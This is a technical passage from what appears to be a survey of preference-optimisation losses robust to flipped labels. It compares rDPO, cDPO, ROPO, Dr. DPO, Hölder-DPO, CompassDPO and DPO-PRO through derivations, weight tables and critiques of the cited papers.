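The forward and backward corrections can differ a good deal on finite data. *Skeptical Deep Learning with Distribution Correction* (2018) cites earlier classification experiments in which the forward correction was more accurate, although the backward one seems better in theory. Chowdhury and colleagues compared rDPO with DPO, cDPO and two other preference losses, but not with the forward loss, so their results don't show that an unbiased loss is needed.

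Toner (2023), in *Label Noise*, shows that forward correction is also not enough to stop a network from overfitting a finite dataset, even with the true noise model. He proposes holding the training loss above a floor estimated from the average noise rate alone. For coin-toss flips at ε = 0.4, no model can have an expected DPO loss below 0.673 on fresh labels. DPO starts at 0.693, the loss of a model that gives every pair even odds. A training loss well below 0.673 is therefore a sign that the model has begun to memorise. Toner's experiments use classifiers, but the floor would be simple to try with DPO.

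### Why removing the bias raises the variance

rDPO's targets of 3 and −2 are five units apart, where DPO's are one unit apart. Averages of rDPO's targets therefore have five times the chance error. In general the factor is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10 per cent and 10 at 45 per cent.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on the number of labels. Suppose the goal is to estimate the preference of 0.9 from $n$ noisy labels on the same choice. DPO's estimate settles on 0.58, an error of 0.32 that no amount of data removes. rDPO's has no such bias but a larger chance error, and its average squared error becomes the smaller of the two once

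$$n > \frac{q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}\left(\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

where $q$ is the diluted share. For $p = 0.9$ this takes about 13 labels at a flip rate of 10 per cent, 57 at 40 per cent and 190 at 45 per cent. For a preference of 60 to 40 at a flip rate of 40 per cent, it takes more than 900. A language model pools evidence from many prompts, so these are not the numbers of labels each pair needs. They do show why correction is hardest where contamination is worst.

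Chowdhury and colleagues multiply the loss by $1-2\varepsilon$, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and analyse the variance of the result. The flips add a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)g^2$ to this scaled loss, which stays bounded even as ε approaches one half. But the scaling also shrinks the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not improve. In the loss's original scale, this variance is $6g^2$ at ε = 0.4 and about $25g^2$ at ε = 0.45.

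Because the rDPO loss has no floor, chance error in the labels can also push the best margin to infinity. The best margin for a choice is finite only if the observed share of labels lies between ε and $1-\varepsilon$. At ε = 0.4, that range is 40 to 60 per cent, and the expected share for $p = 0.9$ is 58 per cent. Even with 100 labels on that one choice, the observed share has about a 38 per cent chance of being 60 per cent or more, in which case the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

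Despite all this variance, rDPO makes only the size of the margins more accurate. For a single choice, its estimate is above one half exactly when DPO's is, so the two always rank the responses the same way. The rankings can differ when the model shares what it learns across pairs, but in Luo and colleagues' simulation, correcting random flips barely improved the direction of the margins.

A user can also restore the size of the margins without knowing ε. The clearest case is IPO, a variant of DPO whose loss is the squared distance between the margin and a target of 0.5. Chowdhury and colleagues note that their correction applies to IPO too. Expanding the corrected loss gives

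$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(g-\tfrac12)^2 - \varepsilon(g+\tfrac12)^2}{1-2\varepsilon} = \Big(g - \frac{1}{2(1-2\varepsilon)}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}$$

At ε = 0.4, the correction moves IPO's target margin from 0.5 to 2.5. Since the margin is β times a difference of log-probability ratios, ordinary IPO with β cut to a fifth has the same minimum, so tuning β can already achieve what the correction does. For DPO, the equivalence is only approximate and holds only for preferences that are close to even, because flips shrink clear preferences more. Even so, a fair test of rDPO needs a DPO baseline with its own tuned β and learning rate.

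The same algebra works for other methods. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) applies the unbiased correction to 2D-DPO, which scores separate segments of each response on several qualities. The argument about variance also holds for 2D-DPO.

### What the rDPO guarantee covers

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in rDPO's fitted parameters, and with it the shortfall in reward compared with the best policy, is at most of the order

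$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. The error therefore shrinks to zero eventually, but at ε = 0.4 reaching a given shortfall still takes about 25 times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, the same factor that counting labels gives.

The result assumes that clean preferences follow a model such as Bradley–Terry, that flips are independent and equally likely for every pair, and that the learner knows ε. It also assumes a log-linear policy, which for a language model means that training changes only the weights of the last layer. Finally, the reference model must have good coverage, meaning that its responses vary in every direction the features can take. Otherwise, the data would not constrain some of the parameters.

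Even then, the bound shows how the error scales but is far too loose to predict its size. Its constant includes $1/\gamma$, where γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the margins the policy can produce. If margins can reach 5, γ is about 0.0066, and the number of pairs the guarantee requires grows by a factor of $1/\gamma^2$, or roughly 23,000.

When all of a neural network's parameters are trained, the bound has a second term that depends on how curved the network is as a function of those parameters. This term gets larger as ε approaches one half and doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that rDPO on a large network will approach the right answer with more data. The theorem also doesn't compare rDPO with DPO on the same noisy labels, because the paper's DPO bound is for clean labels. The case for rDPO on real models therefore has to come from experiments,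 and Chowdhury and colleagues report favourable results on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### Setting the flip rate too low or too high

Suppose the true flip rate is ε and the user enters $e$. With unlimited labels, rDPO then fits

$$\hat p = \frac12 + \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1-2e}\Big(p - \frac12\Big)$$

and cDPO fits the same expression with $(1-2\varepsilon)(1-2e)$ in place of the fraction. For a true flip rate of 40 per cent and $p = 0.9$:

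| Assumed flip rate | rDPO fits | cDPO fits | Range of rDPO's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.564 | 0.13 to 1.13 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.548 | 0.33 to 1.33 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.532 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| 40% (correct) | 0.90 | 0.516 | 2 to 3 |
| 42% | 1.00, no finite margin | 0.513 | 2.6 to 3.6 |
| 45% | 1.30, no finite margin | 0.508 | 4.5 to 5.5 |

If the assumed rate is too low, rDPO lands between DPO and the right answer. Most of the correction comes as the assumed rate nears the true one. At an assumed rate of 30 per cent, rDPO has moved just over a third of the way from 0.58 to 0.90. Assuming too high a rate is much worse. An overestimate of two percentage points is enough to remove the finite optimum for this preference, and a fifth of a point is enough for a preference of 99 to 1. cDPO keeps a finite optimum, but a higher assumed rate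 always weakens the preference it learns.

Setting the assumed flip rate ε too high does less damage in a short training run than the table implies, because the model never gets near the optimum. At high assumed rates, rDPO is close to a purely linear loss. *Skeptical Deep Learning with Distribution Correction* credits earlier work with proving that this linear loss is robust to symmetric flips. Flips at any rate below one half shrink its expected gradient without changing its direction. The learning rate and the number of steps then determine how far the model moves, and the exact value of ε matters little.

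When the flip rate is uncertain, a low estimate is safer than a high one. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) similarly recommends mixing the assumed noise with an assumption of no noise for backward correction in classifiers. An equal mix lowers an assumed flip rate from 40 per cent to 20 per cent and cuts rDPO's largest weight from 3 to 1.33.

A single flip rate can also give the wrong result when it matches the true average. For example, annotators might mislabel 50 per cent of the pairs in which the shorter response is better and 30 per cent of those in which the longer one is. If the two cases are equally common, the average is 40 per cent. For a pair on which clean preferences would be evenly split, the shorter response then wins 40 per cent of the labels. From this, rDPO with ε = 0.4 estimates a probability of zero that the shorter response is preferred. DPO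 would have fitted 0.40, which is closer to the true value of 0.5. Natarajan and colleagues' original construction allows for two rates, but the user has to know both.

The flip rate is known when a privacy scheme flips labels at random, because the scheme's designer sets the rate. The flips happen before anyone stores the labels, so no record reveals what an annotator chose. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies the case where an adversary also corrupts some labels. In its linear models, corruption after the privacy step is harder to handle than corruption before it. rDPO's targets suggest why. A label corrupted before the step goes through the same random flips as any other, so correcting for those flips restores its normal influence. A label corrupted afterwards doesn't go through the flips but is still corrected for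 them, which at a flip rate of ε = 0.4 makes its influence five times too large. The same would apply to any error that the assumed flip rate leaves out.

### How people choose ε, and whether they can estimate it

Hugging Face's trainer and PyTorch's *DPOLoss* both set the flip rate to 0 by default, which gives ordinary DPO, so most users of the standard software never choose a correction. In 2024, the documentation for version 0.9.4 of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* described both cDPO and rDPO, each controlled by a setting called label smoothing. The same value would weaken the push on every pair under cDPO and strengthen it under rDPO. The current documentation no longer describes cDPO.

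It gives 0.1 as a typical value for rDPO and attributes the recommendation to Chowdhury and colleagues. Their evidence is one experiment, in which they trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, on Anthropic-HH with ε set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The best accuracy on held-out pairs came from 0.1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. Yeh and colleagues' relabelling reversed 25 per cent of a sample from Anthropic-HH, which is above that range. Low values are still sensible for rDPO because guessing too high is much worse than guessing too low.

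Held-out accuracy cannot be used to estimate the flip rate. With unlimited labels, models trained with any assumed rate below one half would rank a given pair the same way, so differences in accuracy come from finite data and from how far training moved the model. The held-out labels are also noisy. At a flip rate of 40 per cent, two models whose true accuracies differ by two points will differ by only 0.4 points on these labels. The assumed rate that gives the highest accuracy is a tuning parameter for one model and one training budget, and shouldn't be reported as the share of wrong labels. Comparing rDPO's held-out loss across values of ε is no better, because changing ε changes the loss itself.

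A deeper obstacle to estimating ε from the labels is that different flip rates can produce the same win rate. A response that wins 58 per cent of the labels may have a clean preference of 0.9 and a flip rate of 40 per cent, or a clean preference of 0.58 and no flips. Separating these cases takes outside information, such as a set of pairs on which everyone would agree. If the better response wins only 60 per cent of those labels, the flip rate is 40 per cent. Without such pairs, the estimate has to rely on the exact shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, for instance on how far the fitted margins depart from additivity. Any other departure from Bradley–Terry would then be mistaken for label noise.

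Recent methods try to avoid using a single flip rate. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates a flip probability for each pair during training. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, its estimates averaged 0.473 for the flipped pairs and 0.197 for the others. These averages imply an overall flip rate of about 25 per cent, which is reasonably close to 20 per cent, and errors already in the data may explain some of the gap. The estimates are much less reliable for individual pairs. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unmodified pair about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

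*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) keeps all weights positive, which avoids rDPO's missing floor. It allows different flip rates in the two directions and works out how much more weight a label for a response needs than a label against it:

$$\frac{w_{\text{for}}}{w_{\text{against}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.58$, the ratio is about 6.5. The formula requires $p$, the clean preference that training is supposed to find, so the method uses the model's current margin instead. As a result, a model that has already learned some wrong labels may give those labels extra weight.

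A small set of trusted labels would avoid this circularity. In their simulation, Luo and colleagues tuned the constants of their reweighting method on clean validation data, and its fitted weights then had the lowest error of the methods they compared under random flips. Fujisawa and colleagues' Hölder-DPO instead estimates the flip rate from a model trained with a loss that doesn't need that rate as an input.

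## Can a loss function ignore wrong labels without knowing how many there are?

A loss function can discount many wrong labels without knowing what fraction are wrong, provided that most labels are right and the model learns the majority pattern early. Several variants of DPO attempt this by giving a pair less weight when the model assigns its label a very low probability, whereas standard DPO gives such pairs the most weight. This also reduces the influence of correct labels to which the model assigns low probability.

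### Influence functions and the redescending property

Statisticians use an influence function to describe how far bad data can move an estimate. Fit a model to clean data, replace a tiny fraction ε of the data with contaminated points, and fit it again. The influence function is the rate at which the fitted parameters θ* change as ε rises from zero:

$$\mathrm{IF} = \frac{\partial \theta^*(\varepsilon)}{\partial \varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{flipped}}\big[\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big]$$

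Here $H$ is the average curvature of the loss on the clean data. The average of a list of numbers has an unbounded influence function, because a single extreme value can move it any distance. The median's influence function is bounded, because an extreme value only counts as one more value on its side. With a redescending estimator, a point's influence grows at first with its distance from the estimate and then falls back to zero, so values that are extreme enough have no effect.

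For preference pairs, the counterpart of distance is how strongly the model disagrees with the label. The curvature $H$ comes from the clean data, so a flipped pair's influence depends on its gradient weight. Fujisawa and colleagues call a loss redescending if this influence falls to zero as the margin goes to minus infinity. In that limit, DPO's weight approaches 1, so the pair's influence is bounded but does not fall to zero. With an assumed flip rate of 40 per cent, cDPO's weight approaches 0.6 and rDPO's approaches 3. IPO uses a squared loss, so its weight grows without limit.

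The paper by Fujisawa and colleagues has a minus before the second term of its cDPO loss where there should be a plus. With the minus, the formula is rDPO's loss multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. Both versions have the same limiting weight, $1-\varepsilon$, so the conclusion that cDPO does not redescend still holds. But if the training code had the same error, the results reported for cDPO would be for a rescaled rDPO.

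### ROPO

Liang and colleagues built ROPO by adding a bounded term to DPO's loss $\ell(g)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big[\ell(g) + \alpha\,\sigma(-g)\big], \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-g)\big(1+\alpha\,\sigma(g)\big)$$

The added term, $\sigma(-g)$, is the probability the model gives to the opposite label. It never exceeds 1, whereas $\ell(g)$ grows without limit as the model disagrees more with the label. The parameter α sets how much the bounded term counts, and the fraction in front keeps a pair's largest weight at 1. At α = 14, the value in the main experiments, the weight peaks near a margin of 0 and falls towards 0.25 as the margin becomes very negative. ROPO therefore reduces the influence of such a pair but doesn't remove it. The weight would fall towards 0 with the bounded term alone, but the DPO loss that remains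 prevents this.

Liang and colleagues deliberately keep some of the DPO loss because, with unlimited labels, the bounded term alone would make the model learn every majority preference as a certainty. It would learn a 60 to 40 preference as 100 to 0, which they worry could discriminate against minorities. Mixing in the DPO loss keeps the fitted probability below 1. For a response that people prefer with probability 0.9, the mixture fits about 0.86 when 40 per cent of labels are flipped, compared with 0.58 for DPO alone. With clean labels, the mixture overshoots to 0.99.

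ROPO also filters the data during training. It drops the fraction ρ of pairs with the highest loss, trains on the rest, and repeats. For each dropped pair, it samples new responses from the model and pairs them with the two original responses, always labelling the model's response as rejected. It then adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the training set. ROPO never estimates the flip rate, but ρ is still a guess about how much to remove. Liang and colleagues recommend 20 per cent.

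They argue that the bounded term separates flipped pairs from correct ones better than DPO's loss does. According to their theorem, DPO's loss is sure to separate them only if the model is close to the loss's optimum, within four percentage points when 30 per cent of labels are flipped and both preferences are 60 to 40. For the bounded term, the limit is 50 points, but its optimum is always 0 or 1, so being within 50 points of it means ranking the two responses correctly. DPO's loss is also higher on the flipped pair when the model ranks both pairs correctly.

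The DPO and ROPO losses both fall steadily as the margin rises, so for a given model they rank the pairs in the same order. Any advantage in filtering must come from what the model learned. There is some evidence that ROPO has such an advantage. Among the 20 per cent of training pairs with the highest loss, 60 per cent were flipped for a Llama-2-7B model trained with ROPO, compared with about 34 per cent for one trained with DPO.

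### Dr. DPO

Junkang Wu and colleagues introduced Dr. DPO in 2024. It changes how the losses of different pairs combine:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(g)^{1/\beta'}\Big], \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{\sigma(g)^{1/\beta'}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(g)^{1/\beta'}\big]}\;\sigma(-g)$$

The averages run over all the pairs in the dataset or, in practice, the batch. The parameter β′ controls how sharply the loss down-weights pairs that the model ranks against their labels, and with a very large β′ the loss reduces to ordinary DPO. The name stands for distributionally robust DPO. Such methods usually give high-loss examples more weight to protect against the worst case, but this loss gives them less.

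Dr. DPO appears to redescend, because the first factor of the weight goes to zero as the margin becomes very negative. Fujisawa and colleagues claim to prove that it doesn't. Their derivation starts with the correct gradient, whose denominator is an average over the whole dataset, but their theorem replaces this with an average over only the flipped pairs. If the margins of all the flipped pairs go to minus infinity together, that average shrinks as fast as the numerator, and the average weight stays near 1. The average over the whole dataset doesn't shrink this way, because the clean pairs keep it above zero.

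A simpler argument avoids the denominator. The logarithm is increasing, so minimising Dr. DPO's loss is the same as maximising the average of $\sigma(g)^{1/\beta'}$. Each pair's weight there is proportional to $\sigma(g)^{1/\beta'}\sigma(-g)$, which approaches zero as the margin becomes very negative. Dr. DPO therefore meets the definition of redescending, contrary to the paper's claim that Hölder-DPO was the first DPO variant to do so.

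### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues start from the fact that DPO fits the labels by minimising a KL divergence, which charges an unlimited price for giving an observed label a very low probability. They replace it with a member of the Hölder family of divergences, for which the price is limited. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Hölder}} = -(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(g)^{\gamma} + \gamma\,\sigma(g)^{1+\gamma}$$

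The derivative of $\sigma(g)$ is $\sigma(g)\sigma(-g)$, so the gradient weight is

$$\gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(g)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-g)\big[1-\sigma(g)\big] = \gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(g)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-g)^2$$

The parameter γ controls how strongly the loss discounts disagreement, and the paper uses γ = 2 by default. At this setting, the weight is 0.375 at a margin of 0 and about 0.002 at a margin of −4, where DPO's weight is 0.98.

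The theorem in the paper has only one factor of $\sigma(-g)$, because the second term of its loss is an integral that no single pair can affect. The training code replaces the integral with an average over the training pairs, including the flipped ones, which adds the other factor. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is coarse. The loss used in training therefore differs slightly from the one in the theorem, although the weight goes to zero in both cases.

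The table compares the weights. The Dr. DPO column assumes that $\sigma(g)$ averages 0.5 across the batch, as it does when training starts.

| Margin $g$ | DPO | ROPO, α = 14 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
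| 2 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Consider again a model with a margin of 2 in the right direction on every pair, trained on data in which 40 per cent of the labels are flipped. Under DPO, the flipped pairs supply 83 per cent of the total weight. Their share is about 50 per cent under ROPO, 40 per cent under Dr. DPO and under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, and almost zero under Hölder-DPO with γ = 6.

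### Why random flips cancel

In the table, the columns for Dr. DPO and for Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 are symmetric, so a pair at a margin of −2 has the same weight as one at +2. This symmetry is a different property from redescending, and it protects against random flips at any rate below one half.

At γ = 2, Hölder-DPO's loss is $-3\sigma(g)^2 + 2\sigma(g)^3$. Adding the loss for the opposite label always gives −1, whatever the margin. If a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random, the expected loss for a pair is therefore

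$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(g) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(-g) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(g) - \varepsilon$$

The flips scale down the expected loss and add a constant, but they don't move its minimum. Throughout training, the expected gradient points in the same direction as it would with clean labels and is $1-2\varepsilon$ times as long, so the user doesn't need to know the flip rate $\varepsilon$.

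The bounded term in ROPO works in the same way, since $\sigma(-g)$ and $\sigma(g)$ add up to 1. Dr. DPO maximises the average of $\sigma(g)$ when β′ = 1, which *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the original Dr. DPO paper. Maximising this average is the same as minimising ROPO's bounded term, except that Dr. DPO rescales the step for each batch. Three methods with quite different justifications therefore have the same protection at or near their usual settings.

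Even so, a flip rate of 40 per cent requires about 25 times as many labels. Symmetric losses also discard information about how strong a preference is. With unlimited labels, they push the margin towards infinity for whichever response most labels favour, even if the majority is tiny.

Redescending alone doesn't give the same protection. At γ = 1, Hölder-DPO's loss is $(1-\sigma(g))^2$ minus a constant. It redescends because its weight, $2\sigma(g)\sigma(-g)^2$, approaches zero at very negative margins. But with unlimited labels, it fits the observed share of labels, just as DPO does.

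Results from Fujisawa and colleagues fit this account. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from prompts in the IMDb dataset, and scored its output with a sentiment classifier. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the average score was 0.898 at γ = 1 and 0.942 at γ = 2, and stayed between 0.945 and 0.956 for values of γ from 4 to 8. The largest improvement came between γ = 1, which learns the diluted preference, and γ = 2, where flips cancel.

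A falling weight also slows memorisation. A large enough network could still lower its loss by fitting all the wrong labels, but under Hölder-DPO the gradient from flipped pairs is so small that training may end before the model learns them. On IMDb, the reward kept rising with more training under Hölder-DPO but levelled off early under the other methods.

### What the guarantee says about heavy contamination

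An influence function describes the effect of raising the contamination rate slightly above zero. It is a straight-line approximation, which can be very inaccurate at 40 per cent contamination. For a clean preference of 0.9, DPO's fitted margin starts at 2.20 and initially falls by 8.9 per unit of ε. Extending that line to ε = 0.4 gives a margin of −1.36, at which the model would rank the worse response higher. The actual margin is 0.32, so the model still ranks the pair correctly.

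The proofs also assume that the gradients of the log-probabilities are bounded and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the fitted parameters. The second condition rarely holds for a large neural network, because many combinations of parameters give the same outputs.

For heavy contamination, Fujisawa and colleagues rely on a separate condition, the tail assumption. They assume that a model that has learned the true preferences would give flipped labels such low probabilities that the average of $\sigma(g)^{\gamma}$ over them is close to zero. The flipped pairs then contribute almost nothing to the loss, however many there are.

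This assumption is reasonable when preferences are clear. If people prefer one response 90 per cent of the time, the flipped label has a true probability of 0.1, and its square is 0.01. For a 60 to 40 preference, the square is 0.16 for the flipped label and 0.36 for the correct one, so the flipped pair still contributes nearly half as much as a correct pair. A higher γ helps in this case, but for a tie the two contributions are equal whatever the value of γ. Human annotators treated about a third of pairs as equal in one of the datasets discussed earlier, so the assumption will often fail for a substantial part of the data.

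The assumption also applies only close to the true parameters. It can explain why a good model would stay good under this loss, but not why training would produce one from a reference model, where every margin starts at 0. Correct and flipped pairs have equal weights at the start, so progress depends on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones. The symmetry argument depends on the same condition.

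### Estimating the flip rate and finding the flipped pairs

Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many labels are wrong. It does this by fitting the model with an extra scale factor ξ. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs are flipped and the loss ignores them, the best value of ξ should be about $1-\varepsilon$, the fraction of pairs that are not flipped.

In practice, the direct formula for ξ always gives a value of at least 1, which would mean no contamination. Fujisawa and colleagues fix this by multiplying it by the model's average probability for the observed labels. The result is

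$$\hat\xi = \frac{\text{average of } \sigma(g)}{\text{average of } \sigma(g) \text{ weighted by } \sigma(g)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \hat\varepsilon = 1-\hat\xi$$

The paper uses this factor because it keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. The factor also gives the exact answer if the model assigns a probability of 1 to every correct label and 0 to every flipped one. The last step should take the maximum of 0 and $1-\hat\xi$. The paper writes the minimum, which would always return 0 because $\hat\xi$ never exceeds 1.

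The weighted average in the denominator of the rewritten formula gives more weight to pairs whose labels the model considers more probable, so $\hat\varepsilon$ is large when the model gives some labels much higher probabilities than others. Flipped labels can cause this, but so can differences in difficulty. Suppose every label is correct, and the model gives half of them a probability of 0.95 and the other half, which are ties, 0.5. The estimated contamination is then 15 per cent with γ = 2 and 23 per cent with γ = 6.

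The estimate can also be too low. Suppose that 40 per cent of labels are flipped and the model ranks every pair correctly with the same confidence. With γ = 2, the formula gives 35 per cent if that confidence is 0.9, 23 per cent if it is 0.75 and 6 per cent if it is 0.6.

The method looks for flipped pairs by sorting the data by $\sigma(g)$ and flagging the lowest fraction $\hat\varepsilon$. In the IMDb experiment, 40 per cent of the 10,000 training labels were flipped. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were flipped. The last two columns follow from the estimate and the precision.

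| γ | Estimated flip rate | Precision | Share of flipped pairs found | Flip rate after removing flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.64 | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 24% | 0.93 | 55% | 24% |
| 4 | 31% | 0.89 | 69% | 18% |
| 6 | 41% | 0.83 | 86% | 10% |
| 8 | 44% | 0.79 | 86% | 10% |

At the default γ = 2, most of the flagged pairs were flipped, but the method missed nearly half of the flipped pairs, and 24 per cent of the remaining labels were still wrong. At γ = 6 the estimated flip rate was almost exactly right, but a user with real data couldn't know to choose 6 without already knowing the true rate. For a fixed set of probabilities, a higher γ always gives a higher estimate, so some value will match almost any rate.

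With γ = 2, the estimates were accurate up to a true flip rate of 20 per cent and then levelled off. Fujisawa and colleagues say that the method still ranks datasets reliably by noise level. That is true when comparing versions of the same data with different amounts of flipping, but datasets also differ in how many pairs have two responses of nearly equal quality, which changes the estimate.

The IMDb data suited the method well. The sentiment classifier supplied the correct labels, and the experimenters removed near ties, meaning pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less. The estimates and the detection of flipped pairs were nearly perfect on Golden HH, an edited version of Anthropic-HH in which the preferred responses come from GPT-4. A model could identify many flipped pairs in that dataset from GPT-4's style in the rejected response, without comparing the quality of the two responses.

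### Cleaning the Anthropic-HH dataset

Fujisawa and colleagues also applied Hölder-DPO to the original Anthropic-HH data, without adding any flips, using Phi-2, a language model with fewer than 3 billion parameters. They estimated contamination at about 25 per cent, which matches the share of labels that Yeh and colleagues' relabellers reversed. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dataset with many close calls can produce a similar estimate with no flips.

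They then removed the flagged pairs and trained several methods on the rest. The win rate rose for every method, and both DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. If this holds elsewhere, the robust loss may be more useful for preparing data than for training the final model.

The gain doesn't show that the removed labels were flipped. The paper prints two of the removed examples. In one, a user asks how to take cocaine, and in the other, where to hide a camera among someone's belongings. Both the preferred and the rejected responses go along with these requests. Fujisawa and colleagues count the labels as flips because the rejected response is slightly more informative and therefore more helpful. But annotators who cared about harm could reasonably have preferred the less informative one. These examples look more like pairs of two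 bad responses, which Yeh and colleagues found in 25 per cent of their sample.

Removing such pairs may well improve training, whatever their labels. Swapping their labels would be riskier, since that would train the model to give more help with harmful requests. A useful comparison would remove an equal number of pairs with the lowest margins under ordinary DPO. This would show how much of the gain depends on Hölder-DPO's loss and how much comes from dropping pairs that any model would fit poorly.

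### CompassDPO and DPO-PRO

CompassDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, compares pairs within each batch instead of applying a fixed function of the margin. It has two steps. The first mixes the loss for the given label with the loss for the opposite one:

$$\tilde\ell = (1-w)\,\ell(g) + w\,\ell(-g)$$

This is cDPO's loss with a separate $w$ for each pair. The method scores each pair by how much lower its loss would be with the labels swapped, which equals $-g$. Only the few pairs with the most negative margins get a positive $w$, and the rest get $w = 0$. The average $w$ across the batch can't exceed a budget, 0.3 by default. Mixing starts only after the first 30 per cent of training steps.

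The second step limits the largest losses. It sets a threshold τ at the 70th percentile of the losses in the batch and pulls each loss above it part of the way down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Compass}} = (1-\lambda)\,\tilde\ell + \lambda\tau$$

The value of λ is higher for pairs with larger losses, and it also rises when many margins in the batch are negative. If training treats $w$, λ and τ as constants, the weight of a pair is

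$$(1-\lambda)\big(\sigma(-g) - w\big)$$

CompassDPO gives a pair with $w$ close to 1 a negative weight, which pushes the model against the given label. The other losses in this section at most ignore such a pair.

Liu and colleagues call the second step soft because it keeps the gradients of difficult pairs. At the default settings, however, the cap can remove up to 87 per cent of the gradient from the average pair above the threshold early in training, when positive and negative margins are about equally common. When λ reaches 1, the pair has no effect.

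CompassDPO doesn't need the flip rate as an input, but its settings imply one. It can reverse at most 30 per cent of the labels in a batch, and it limits the losses of the top 30 per cent. At a flip rate of 40 per cent, it couldn't reverse every wrong label even if it identified them all. Liu and colleagues tested flip rates of up to 30 per cent, on a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

DPO-PRO, from 2025, estimates the probability that the labelled response is better, allows that probability to vary within a range, and trains on the worst case. If $q$ is the probability it uses, the weight is $q - \sigma(g)$, and the sign of the margin determines which $q$ is worst. When the model agrees with the label, DPO-PRO uses the lowest $q$ in the range, which discourages overconfidence. When the model disagrees, it uses the highest $q$, which pushes the model harder towards the label. DPO-PRO therefore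 protects against trusting weak preferences too much but does not ignore wrong labels. The width of the range is an extra parameter, and the protection depends on the true probability being inside the range.

### When the label is right and the model is wrong

All the losses that discount disagreement also discount difficult pairs with correct labels, because those pairs have negative margins too. Suppose a model learns early on that longer answers are usually better. It will then have negative margins on correctly labelled pairs in which the shorter answer won. DPO would give those pairs extra weight and eventually correct the mistake. Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 gives a pair at a margin of −4 about one two-hundredth of its starting weight, so the mistake may last.

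With a larger γ, even unlimited labels may not correct it. Suppose a response wins a share $q$ of the labels for some choice, with $q$ above one half. For γ above 2, the average push on the margin changes direction at

$$g = -\frac{1}{\gamma-2}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Above this point, training moves the model towards the response that most labels favour. Below it, the minority of labels that agree with the model have more influence than the majority, so training makes the mistake worse. For a clean preference of 0.9 and γ = 6, the turning point is at a margin of −0.55, but it moves to −0.08 when 40 per cent of labels are flipped. Under heavy contamination, the setting that gave the best flip-rate estimate on IMDb can therefore correct only very small early errors. A real model shares what it learns across prompts, so evidence from related pairs could still correct larger ones.

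Two experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that these risks are real. When CompassDPO mixed in the opposite labels from the first training step, it did worse than ordinary DPO. Warm-ups lasting between 10 and 40 per cent of training gave good results that varied little. Early margins are apparently too unreliable to decide which labels to distrust.

The other experiment removed the high-loss pairs instead of reducing their influence. Llama-3.2-3B then gave slightly fewer unsafe answers on average, but it scored lower on tests of knowledge and conversation and refused more harmless requests. Some of the pairs that looked like mistakes had been useful for training.

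## Can the wrong labels be found and repaired?

A flipped label still holds information, because reversing it gives a correct one. Several methods therefore estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, then drop, reverse or give less weight to the suspect ones. The estimate usually comes from a language model trained on the same labels, so the model's mistakes can end up in the repaired data.

### From a margin to a probability

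Suppose that a model's margins are accurate, so that $\sigma(g)$ is the true chance that people prefer the response labelled preferred. If labels flip at random at rate ε, Bayes' rule gives the probability $c$ that an observed label is not a flip:

$$c = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(g)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(g) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-g)} = \sigma\Big(g + \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

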